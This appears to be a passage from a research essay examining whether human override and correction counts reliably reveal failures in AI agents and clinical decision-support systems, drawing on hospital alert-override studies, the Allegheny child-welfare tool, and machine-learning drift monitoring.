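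Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. Older research on vigilance had shown that people miss rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening tasks the image stays in view until the person moves on. Reviewing an AI's output is more like screening in this respect, but reading a refund proposal is not a visual search, and the size of the effect could be quite different.

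Part of the explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something they seldom see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as this kind of shift in the response threshold. Habit can also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes observers who get so used to answering "absent" that they do so too soon, much as a user might click "approve" before reading the whole prompt.

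Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label images to train AI systems. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking a majority vote among several students slightly raised the miss rate, because when each person is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, the majority is even more likely to miss it. Adding reviewers who share the same bias therefore does not help under majority voting, although a rule that lets any one reviewer reject an output would work differently.

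They then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The researchers varied only the test images mixed in with them, for which participants learned the right answer. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, participants missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When half of the test images were cancerous, participants became more willing to call any image cancerous, so they missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

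This means that corrections in an override log can rise while the AI system stays the same. If the retailer's employees happen to see several bad refund proposals in one week, they may reject more proposals the next week, both bad and acceptable. The effect could also make the correction count more sensitive to real problems. When an agent gets noticeably worse, employees may catch a larger share of its failures, and corrections would then rise faster than the failure rate. This helps only with failures that employees can recognise. When an agent becomes more reliable, employees will probably miss a larger share of the failures that remain.

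The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Of these, only short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on the answers raised the detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

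### Where reviewers did well

Human review can be very effective under other conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors occurred naturally and were so common that reviewers had good reason to look for them. Many speech-recognition errors probably also stand out as a wrong word in an otherwise sensible sentence. The paper warns that omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to notice something missing.

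The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied also did well when a failed check showed them where to look. How hard an AI's output is to check seems to matter in medicine too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. This may be one reason *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found mixed results in the research on human oversight, including cases where operators did catch a system's errors.

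### What falling detection does to a correction count

Suppose a coding agent proposes 100 dangerous commands. Users who catch 17% of them, like Anthropic's testers early in a session, will refuse 17 and let 83 run. If their detection rate falls to 5%, they will refuse 5 and let 95 run. Refusals of dangerous commands drop by 71%, while the number of dangerous commands that run rises by only 14%.

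Anthropic measured the decline in detection only within single sessions, and attention may recover overnight or keep falling over months of routine approvals. But the decline is large enough to account for the drop in the override rate that the retailer's manager saw. If employees' attention fell in the same proportion, and their unneeded overrides fell with it, an override rate of 8% in March would be about 2.4% in September with no change in the agent, close to the 3% on the manager's dashboard.

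## Hospital alert logs: override rates, appropriateness and harm

Hospitals have logged overrides for more than two decades, and their patient records let researchers check afterwards whether an override was right. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if the order matches a rule. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning, often after picking a reason from a menu.

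The machine's output in these logs is a warning, so an override may mean that the warning was pointless or that the doctor made a mistake. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes a harmless case from two Saudi hospitals. A doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from tablets of different strengths could set off several warnings about duplicate drugs, and would be right to override them. Overriding a penicillin warning for a patient who once had a life-threatening reaction to the drug is usually a mistake, but the log records both simply as overrides.

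### How often doctors override and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Researchers who examined the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The range was wider for drug interaction warnings, from 0% to 95%. For warnings about kidney function, the review gives a range of 27% to 87.5%, although its table includes a study that found 12%.

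That study, by Nanji and colleagues, covered 157,483 warnings about outpatient prescriptions. Doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy warnings and 78.0% of kidney warnings, so a dashboard of override rates would show almost no difference between the two types. But the researchers checked a sample of 600 overrides of all types against patients' charts, and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Doctors therefore wrongly overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy warnings and 69 of every 100 kidney warnings.

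The same calculation is possible for other warnings in Poly and colleagues' review and in the Saudi study.

| Type of warning | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Wrong overrides per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Outpatients, kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Boston intensive care, old software, kidney function | 74.4% | 27% | 54 |
| Boston intensive care, new software, kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |
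| Boston intensive care, new software, drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2 |
| Saudi hospitals, duplicate drugs | 94.7% | 86.5% | 13 |
| Saudi hospitals, new drug allergy | 49.3% | 43.2% | 28 |

The last column is approximate because reviewers judged only a sample of the overrides, fewer than 40 in some rows. The differences are still large, and they do not track the override rate. A figure for one type of warning at one hospital also does not predict the figure at another. For example, allergy overrides were among the most reliable in the outpatient study and the least reliable in Saudi Arabia.

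The two Boston rows for kidney function come from the same hospital before and after it replaced its own software with a commercial system. The override rate rose from 74.4% to 97.1%, while wrong overrides fell from 54 to 12 per 100 warnings. About half of the kidney overrides in the new system concerned potassium and magnesium. The old software had issued no kidney warnings for these, and most of the new ones were unimportant. Patients were not necessarily safer, because the new system produced about five times as many warnings overall. If kidney warnings grew in proportion, the total number of wrong overrides would have been slightly higher than before.

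An override rate can also get so high that it has no room to rise. At one hospital, doctors overrode all 42,195 kidney warnings that appeared between May 2017 and April 2018, so the override rate could not have shown a decline in the quality of the warnings or of the doctors' decisions.

### How reviewers judge an override

In the later Boston study, by Wong and colleagues, a group of specialists wrote criteria for each type of warning before the review began. Two pharmacists then read each patient's chart independently, and a third reviewer could settle disagreements. The pharmacists agreed on 92.1% of the overrides. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. Poly and colleagues report kappas from 0.79 to 0.97 across studies.

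High agreement between reviewers shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too lenient or too strict. For example, many doctors give "will monitor" as their reason for an override. Reviewers who accept this reason will probably rate more overrides as appropriate than reviewers who check whether the doctor ordered the follow-up test.

The override reasons in the log are a poor substitute for reading the patient's chart. Alsaidan and colleagues found that doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43%, neither of which explains why the doctor disagreed with the warning.

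Alsaidan and colleagues also judged the warning and the override separately, which most studies do not. Of 307 overridden warnings, 246 followed the software's rules and doctors were right to override 244, so at least 183 were in both groups. In those cases the software worked as designed and the doctor was still right to reject its output, which suggests that the rule was too broad for that patient.

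Few studies examine the warnings that doctors accept. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 382 warnings, of which doctors had overridden 200. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 warnings that doctors did not override were irrelevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the share of irrelevant warnings would be lower in general. But the result shows that doctors may go along with a warning that has no clinical value.

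### Which overrides come before harm

Wong and colleagues also looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a medicine. Doctors in six intensive-care units had overridden 88.5% of 24,231 warnings. The researchers examined 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. In 1,636 cases the patient received the drug. Reviewers checked those patients' charts for harm without knowing whether their colleagues had judged the override appropriate.

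The researchers found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. The risk therefore depended on whether the override was appropriate, which the researchers could establish only by reading charts. Switching off the warnings that doctors were right to ignore would have lowered the hospital's override rate without changing which drugs patients received.

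Patients were also harmed after appropriate overrides. If both rates refer to the 1,636 cases in which patients received the drug, about 43 of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides, because those were far more common. A doctor may reasonably accept a known risk, and the patient may still be harmed.

The sixfold difference is less certain than it looks. The paper's 95% confidence interval, 4.63 to 7.71, is too narrow for only 56 events. Reviewers classed 52 of the events as potential, meaning something other than the drug could have caused them. At least 36 were changes in the QT interval, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity that can warn of a dangerous rhythm. The criteria for judging overrides included the patient's QT interval before treatment, so patients who started with a long interval were more likely to have an override judged inappropriate. They were also more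 likely to cross the threshold for an adverse event whatever the doctor did.

AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier review of more than 47,000 intensive-care overrides, in which researchers identified even fewer adverse drug events (seven). These were also more likely when the doctor had wrongly overridden the warning.

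### Recent override data

Override rates remain near 100% in newer data. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied 101,492 allergy warnings from 2023 at a hospital in Alabama and found that doctors overrode 98.9% of them. The rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not, so an override revealed almost nothing about how serious the warning was.

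Many of those overrides were probably right. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, often after the allergy was on record, and only about a tenth of the warnings concerned the exact drug listed as the allergen. But when there was no record of an earlier dose, doctors still overrode 98.8% of the warnings. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have overridden most warnings out of habit.

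A clinic's override rate can depend heavily on which patients it treats. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, examined 2,361 warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode about 4% of the warnings for patients who had never had a prescription for such a drug, and about 75% for patients whose last prescription was less than 409 days old. A clinic's override rate could therefore rise because more of its patients were renewing prescriptions, even if the warnings and the doctors stayed the same. The researchers chose the 409-day cutoff after looking at the data, which probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, and they did not judge which overrides were appropriate.

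Some overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 warnings about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

Warnings based on machine learning have lower override rates, partly because they appear less often. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes MedGuard, which issued warnings for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 56.55% of them. A similar system, MedAware, had an alert rate of 0.4%, and doctors accepted 43% of its warnings. The Saudi hospitals' rule-based software produced 87 warnings for every 100 drugs ordered. A higher acceptance rate suggests that the warnings are more relevant, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous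 prescriptions went through without a warning.

Advice from large language models is harder to sort into accepted and overridden. At Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in Kenya, staff could press a button in the patient record to get advice from GPT-4o. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. In 62%, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 cases, and in 67 of those (58%) at least part of it appeared in the clinician's final notes. By contrast, clinicians used the advice to fully or partly correct only 22% of the risks in their original notes.

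Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. But the comparison is uneven because some of the harmful advice supported a mistake the clinician had already made. The clinician could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice meant changing the plan. A log of edits would have recorded no change both when a clinician kept a mistake that the advice supported and when a clinician ignored a good correction.

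Penda's next version gave advice automatically and marked serious concerns in red. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested it in a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and more than 9,000 patients. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, followed part of it in 573 and followed all of it in 195. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of these, which an override rate counting only the 232 ignored alerts (23%) would have missed.

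Those decisions made no clear difference to patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the adviser and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the adviser's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also did not compare outcomes after justified and unjustified decisions, so it cannot show whether the unjustified ones were more dangerous.

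### The level claim and AI agents

If the level claim is right, there should be more wrong overrides where doctors override more often. Comparisons between types of warning and between software systems do not support this, but a comparison between individual doctors does. Cho (2014) found that doctors who overrode kidney warnings less often made more appropriate overrides for metformin, a diabetes drug (p = 0.005). Because these warnings were about the same drug, the share of pointless ones probably varied less between doctors, and differences in override rates may have reflected differences in judgement. Override rates may therefore be more useful for comparing people who do the same work with the same system than for comparing systems. Even then, some doctors may have had more patients for whom an override was reasonable.

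Hospital override rates are more like the rate at which people approve an AI agent's requests than the rate at which they override the agent. A doctor who overrides a warning and a programmer who approves a permission prompt both click past an interruption to continue working. The 98.9% override rate in Alabama is therefore a better guide to what might happen if an agent asked for permission too often than to how often people would reject its proposals.

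This reversal also changes where an auditor should look for mistakes. When a doctor wrongly dismisses a warning, the mistake is among the overrides, so a low override rate limits how many such mistakes there can be. Doctors in Boston overrode 2.3% of the warnings about older patients, so although most of those overrides were wrong, there were at most 2.3 wrong overrides per 100 warnings. The retailer's missed refunds are among the approvals, which make up 97 of every 100 proposals when the override rate is 3%. To find them, the retailer would need to check a sample of cases, as the hospital researchers did, but take it from the approvals instead of the overrides.

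Checking an agent's work may also be harder than checking a drug order. Pharmacists could compare an order with published guidelines and then check the chart to see what happened to the patient. The physicians who reviewed the Kenyan model's free-form advice had written criteria and training, but one of them flagged 10 of the 37 cases classed as major safety concerns. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major cases and found that many reflected differences in clinical judgement rather than clear errors.

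## Broken systems and whether overrides revealed the fault

Most of the hospital studies described so far examined alerts that worked as designed. A more direct test is to look back at how people responded to systems that malfunctioned. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cranky comments* for computer alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. The wording of comments from people who overrode an alert indicated whether it was faulty, but the number of comments did not.

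### Complaints in override comments

Users at Partners could type a short comment when they overrode an alert. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. A researcher read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules and checked the complaints against patients' records and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired even once contrary to its stated logic, and as improvable if it did not account for an important fact in a patient's record. By these criteria, 62 rules were broken and 13 were improvable, which together was more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

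Aaron and colleagues then tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules to see which put the 75 faulty ones near the top. The first used the share of times an alert fired that drew a comment. The second used the share of comments containing angry words, phrases or punctuation from a list the researchers had compiled. The third used a simple text classifier trained on a sample of comments that one researcher had marked as worth investigating or not.

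| Ranking | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 0.5 | 12 or 13 |
| How often the alert drew a comment | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments with angry wording | 0.723 | 16 |
| Share of comments picked out by the classifier | 0.738 | 17 |

Ranking the whole list by comment frequency was no better than a random order at identifying faulty rules, and the 20 rules with the most frequent comments included fewer faulty ones than expected by chance. Users also write comments to explain clinical decisions, so a sound rule can attract many of them.

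Comment frequency differs from the override rate. Users can override an alert without typing anything, so a rule overridden 99% of the time could have hardly any comments. The result is still relevant to correction counts in general, because writing a comment takes more effort than clicking past an alert, and one might therefore expect a comment to be a better sign of a fault.

The other two rankings succeeded partly because of the method. The researchers could discover a fault only if a comment gave them a reason to investigate, so they were more likely to find one behind angry comments than bland ones. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings predict malfunctions "only by proxy". They also did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so nobody knows how many of those were faulty.

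One of the broken rules concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was supposed to fire if potassium was below 3.0 or if nobody had measured it for 90 days. But it also fired when the laboratory recorded a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" (blood cells in the sample had burst). One user wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". After the hospital group corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474, which suggests that about half of the earlier alerts had been false.

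A fault of this size would barely have changed the override rate. If doctors override 95% of valid alerts and all of the false ones, the override rate is 95% without the fault and 97.5% when half of the alerts are false.

Some comments also helped the researchers find the cause. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software listed carvedilol under a separate drug class. One user's comment, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", pointed to the mistake, while another's, "you are stupid", showed only that something was wrong.

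Until then, nobody had acted on these complaints. Hospitals keep override comments mainly for audits and do not normally send them to the people who maintain the alerts. A student at Partners happened to be reviewing overrides when he noticed how angry some of the comments were. An earlier collection of 68 alert malfunctions from American healthcare institutions included five that were discovered through override comments, all at Partners and all by chance. Malfunctions were most often discovered through user reports, for example to the help desk. Partners has since started sending its alert team a daily email of all override comments from the previous 24 hours, with the angry ones highlighted. The comments average only 25 characters, so people can read them all, though a language model could now screen them first.

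### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

Staff at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses government records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would later be placed outside the home, the software showed a "mandatory" flag. Staff could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

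Some families' scores were wrong because database queries wrongly returned zero for certain inputs, so a score could leave out a family's past contact with child services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen up to December 2017 with recalculated ones. Most of the original scores were correct or close to it, but enough were wrong to study whether staff treated those scores differently.

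Staff investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those where the flag was a mistake. They also compensated for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. This suggests the extra investigations were justified.

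The evidence about mistaken flags is much weaker than the evidence about low scores. In a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. With so few, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 66% or higher. They also compared these reports with similar reports without a flag, and found signs that a mistaken flag made staff more likely to investigate and that the families with a mistaken flag were less likely to need services. Neither result met their threshold for statistical significance, but both fit automation bias. Staff may have overridden mistaken flags somewhat more often than correct ones and still have followed too many of them.

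The finding about low scores held up better. When the software wrongly omitted a flag, staff investigated about as often as when the flag appeared. But the errors did not affect families at random. Among families with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score had been too low. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that these families were at greater risk than even the recalculated score indicated. Staff may therefore have responded to alarming facts about a family without realising that the score was wrong.

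They could do so because they had the details of the call and could look up the correct records themselves. Many had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the access to this information and the experience probably helped. The retailer's employees would be in a weaker position if they saw only the refund agent's own summary of each claim.

Most of these corrections would not have appeared in an override log, because a score between 11 and 15 carried no instruction that staff could override by investigating. Only the mandatory flags produced formal overrides, and the fault barely changed their number. If staff declined to investigate 43% of the 41 mistakenly flagged reports, instead of the 34% typical of flagged reports, the fault added about four overrides in 17 months.

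Tracking how often staff investigated reports with each score would not have helped the county much either. Suppose one in ten reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15 should have scored higher. Staff would then investigate about 33% of all reports in that range instead of 30%. To see the much larger difference between 60% and 30%, an analyst would have to know which scores were wrong, and would therefore already know about the fault.

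### How the county found and interpreted the problem

The published accounts give few details of how the fault was discovered. De-Arteaga and colleagues write only that it came to light "some time after" the launch, and Fogliato and colleagues add that the county discovered it. Allegheny County (2019) describes a mistake that could explain the zeros. Programmers had written some of the calculations to read data from finalised tables, but during a call the data was still in temporary ones. The county does not identify this as the fault that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, and its account of the technical lessons does not credit staff overrides with revealing any error.

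If this was the cause, it would also explain why pre-launch testing missed the fault. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), researchers had checked that the county's software and their own produced the same scores for the same people. But they used historical records, which were already complete. A calculation that looked in the finalised tables would therefore have found the data it needed during testing, but none during a live call.

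The county was collecting information that might have helped reveal the fault. Supervisors had to document every override of a mandatory flag, someone reviewed those overrides, and managers received monthly quality reports. The county also planned to let staff report scores that looked wrong, but did not expect this to be ready until July 2018, almost two years after the launch. In 2019 it conceded that its original quality checks had been inadequate. The tool calculated about 1,000 variables, many with separate code, which made errors slow to trace. The county said it was building software to raise an alarm when a variable's values changed unexpectedly.

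When the county did discuss overrides, it treated them mainly as a problem with staff. By 2019, staff were following the high-risk flag in about 61% of cases in the largest category of reports. The county explained the overrides by saying that many of the children were older and that the allegations didn't feel like abuse or neglect to staff. It cited hospital data showing that such children did face a higher risk of serious injury, and considered a "stronger approach" to get staff to follow the flags more often. The county may have been right about many of the overrides, but a manager who wants staff to agree with a tool more often has little reason to ask whether a fault in the tool caused some of the disagreements.

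Staff opinion did influence a different decision. The original tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again, and staff increasingly felt that reports that scored high on this measure did not warrant investigation. The county checked the scores against hospital records, found them only weakly related to serious abuse and neglect, and dropped that part of the model in November 2018. The staff's disagreement prompted or supported a useful correction, but the county relied on their explanations and on outside data rather than a count of overrides.

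De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the database fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. A zero next to "previous investigations" would look odd to someone who had just read about three of them. They also warn that staff might have trusted the displayed inputs, stopped looking at the original records, and so corrected fewer of the low scores.

Researchers were eventually able to measure the errors by comparing the original scores with recalculated ones. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) mentions that the county had by then supplied a file of scores re-run without the fault. A company whose AI system calculates from stored data can make the same comparison routinely, whether or not its staff override anything.

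### A spike in overrides at Mayo Clinic

Overrides can also jump when the software is working as programmed. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked at about 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic between January and June 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides stayed steady for eight of these alerts and rose sharply for the other three.

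The researchers investigated one of the three, an alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. A technical team found no error in its logic and no change to the software. At about the same time as the rise, Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19 and began to require masks only around high-risk patients.

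Interviews revealed a problem that predated the spike. Infection-control staff had wanted the alert to help them monitor patients, but Mayo later changed it to interrupt bedside nurses as well. Nurses at the site considered this outside their job, and many were new because of high staff turnover. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them.

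The spike in overrides was a false alarm if "malfunction" means faulty software, but a successful warning if it means any undesired output in a given workflow, as Al Wahsh and colleagues define it. By their definition, the overrides led them to a real defect in the alert's design. Mayo's panel of more than 30 experts had been unfamiliar with the alert, so the defect might have gone unnoticed for much longer without the spike. This case is some of the better evidence that a change in corrections can reveal a hidden problem, though the researchers still needed interviews to find out what the problem was.

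Three alerts had a sharp rise in the number of overrides, but their average override rate (95.3%) was almost the same as that of the eight steady alerts (95.0%). When users override nearly every alert, the number of overrides mostly reflects how often the alert fires.

Several of the steady alerts were also badly designed. One prompted doctors to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished the same task, and staff overrode it 299,523 times out of 303,166. Another, about suicidal thoughts, fired because of old diagnoses such as depression even if the patient had come to hospital for something else. Neither showed a sudden change, so a monitor that detected only such changes would have missed both.

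For these eight alerts, the level of the override rate was more informative. Mayo's experts attributed four of them to poor design or overlapping workflows, and staff overrode those 97% to 99% of the time. The experts said the other four existed for regulatory reasons, and staff overrode those 86% to 96% of the time. However, eight alerts are too few to establish a pattern, and the experts had seen the numbers before giving their opinions. A regulatory alert may also be no more useful to a nurse than a badly designed one.

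### Alerts that stop firing

Some faults give clinicians nothing to override. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for unexplained changes in how often 226 alerts fired at an Oregon hospital over five years. One of the researchers inspected a graph of each alert's activity and found 21 anomalies. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, such as a change in the hospital's patients, and the researchers could not determine the cause of the other nine.

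Three of the four malfunctions silenced an alert or nearly did so:

- An alert about enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, had fired between 60 and 100 times a month. It dropped to fewer than ten in 2015, after routine maintenance replaced the drug record that the alert depended on.
- An alert to give patients a flu vaccine before they went home did not fire in two of the winters studied. An employee had to switch it on by hand each year and was on leave both times.
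- An alert for cancer patients whose height was missing from their record stopped in March 2014, because the hospital had discontinued the department code it was linked to. Doctors need a patient's height to calculate the dose of many chemotherapy drugs.

The fourth malfunction had the opposite effect. An alert about heart patients who were not taking a recommended drug began to fire at least twice as often after someone edited its logic. The edit should have reduced the number of alerts, and nobody could explain the increase.

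Neither the hospital's analysts nor its users had noticed any of the four failures before the study. The three silent failures were easy to miss because few people notice when a warning doesn't appear. Doctors may even welcome fewer interruptions. The override count would have fallen along with the number of alerts.

That count could have revealed the enoxaparin fault if someone had been watching for falls as well as rises. Kassakian and colleagues tested an automated way to do this by applying control charts to the number of times each alert fired. The charts compared each new count with limits based on the past average and flagged it if, for example, it was more than three standard deviations from the average or was the eighth in a row on the same side of it.

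The charts were suitable for 154 of the 226 alerts; the rest had no stable period to serve as a baseline. Among those 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 alerts that the researcher had judged anomalous by eye and 44 that had looked normal, so only 29% of the flags matched an anomaly. These figures measure how well the charts agreed with one person's visual judgement. At least three of the four confirmed malfunctions were among the 62 flagged alerts. Kassakian and colleagues did not investigate the 44 flagged alerts that had looked normal, and some of those may also have been faulty.

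Investigating a flag can take a lot of work. The researchers searched edit histories and work logs and interviewed analysts, pharmacists and clinical staff, and still could not explain nine of the 21 anomalies. In many cases the change had happened years earlier, and the software had overwritten the previous version of the alert. The researchers thought the causes would have been much easier to find if someone had investigated at the time.

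Kassakian and colleagues confirmed faults in about 2% of the alerts they studied, while Aaron and colleagues found faults in 27%. Part of the gap arises because Aaron's study, in Boston, counted an alert as faulty after a single misfire. The two methods also find different faults. A graph of firing rates shows changes, so it misses an alert that has been wrong since its first day. Users' comments can expose such an alert, but only if it fires and annoys someone enough to write. Partners now uses both methods and also tracks edits to the rules and to the medical codes they rely on.

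People can also stop using a system properly without leaving any overrides. In late 2017, when Allegheny County's hotline was short of staff and had more calls than usual, staff began sorting reports into piles by how serious they sounded before running the screening tool. Some reports in the "not serious" pile got high scores when staff ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. Until then, there was no score to override. Supervisors did not report the problem, and the county later said it had been "lucky to catch" it. The county now monitors how long each report waits for a score.

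An AI agent can fail in the same way. Suppose an update changes a product code, and the retailer's agent stops proposing refunds for one kind of faulty appliance. Employees review only the proposals they receive, so they have nothing to reject, and the override rate doesn't change. The retailer could learn of the failure from customer complaints or a drop in proposals for that product, but not from its employees' corrections.

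## Monitoring machine-learning models in production

A drop in the number of proposals a model makes can reveal that it has stopped working, but a model whose answers are getting worse may make as many as before. To measure its accuracy, operators need labels, the correct answers to compare with the model's. Labels often arrive late or never. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and a hospital may wait weeks for further tests to confirm a diagnosis. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, note that hiring experts to label cases can cost too much to do regularly. Software that extracts labels from medical records is cheaper, but a change in the patient population can make those labels wrong too.

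Many operators have no regular measure of accuracy. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of harm. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, who kept models accurate mainly by retraining them often on recent data. Some received so many false alarms from automated checks that they ignored most alerts.

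A good substitute for accuracy would be available immediately and would fall when accuracy falls. The usual candidates are changes in the model's inputs or outputs, its confidence, and corrections by its users.

### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can work out a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assuming something about what has changed, because the same data can be consistent with very different error rates.

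Suppose the retailer has a simple filter that treats every refund claim without a receipt as fraudulent. Out of 1,000 claims, 900 have receipts and are honest. The other 100 have no receipt, and half of them are fraudulent, so the filter makes 50 errors. A few months later, 200 of every 1,000 claims have no receipt. The retailer can't tell from this count alone whether the filter is making more errors. If half of the 200 claims are still fraudulent, it makes 100 errors. But if fraud has become more common while honest customers lose their receipts as often as before, about 156 of the 200 are fraudulent and the filter makes only about 44 errors.

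Most methods choose between such explanations by assumption. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), they commonly assume that the mix of inputs may change but the correct answer for a given input does not. This assumption fails if, for example, the retailer shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30. The claims look the same as before, but many of the agent's approvals are now wrong.

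### Changes in inputs and outputs

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A drift detector compares a recent sample with an older one and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be chance. Anyone who uses the detector as a substitute for measuring accuracy is assuming that unfamiliar data leads to more errors.

Kore and colleagues tested data drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the first wave of the pandemic after a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over 14 conditions, hardly changed, so the alarm was false as a warning of lower average accuracy. However, in related tests with artificial changes in the patient mix, scores for single conditions changed more than the averages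 did, so a stable average could have hidden a problem with one disease.

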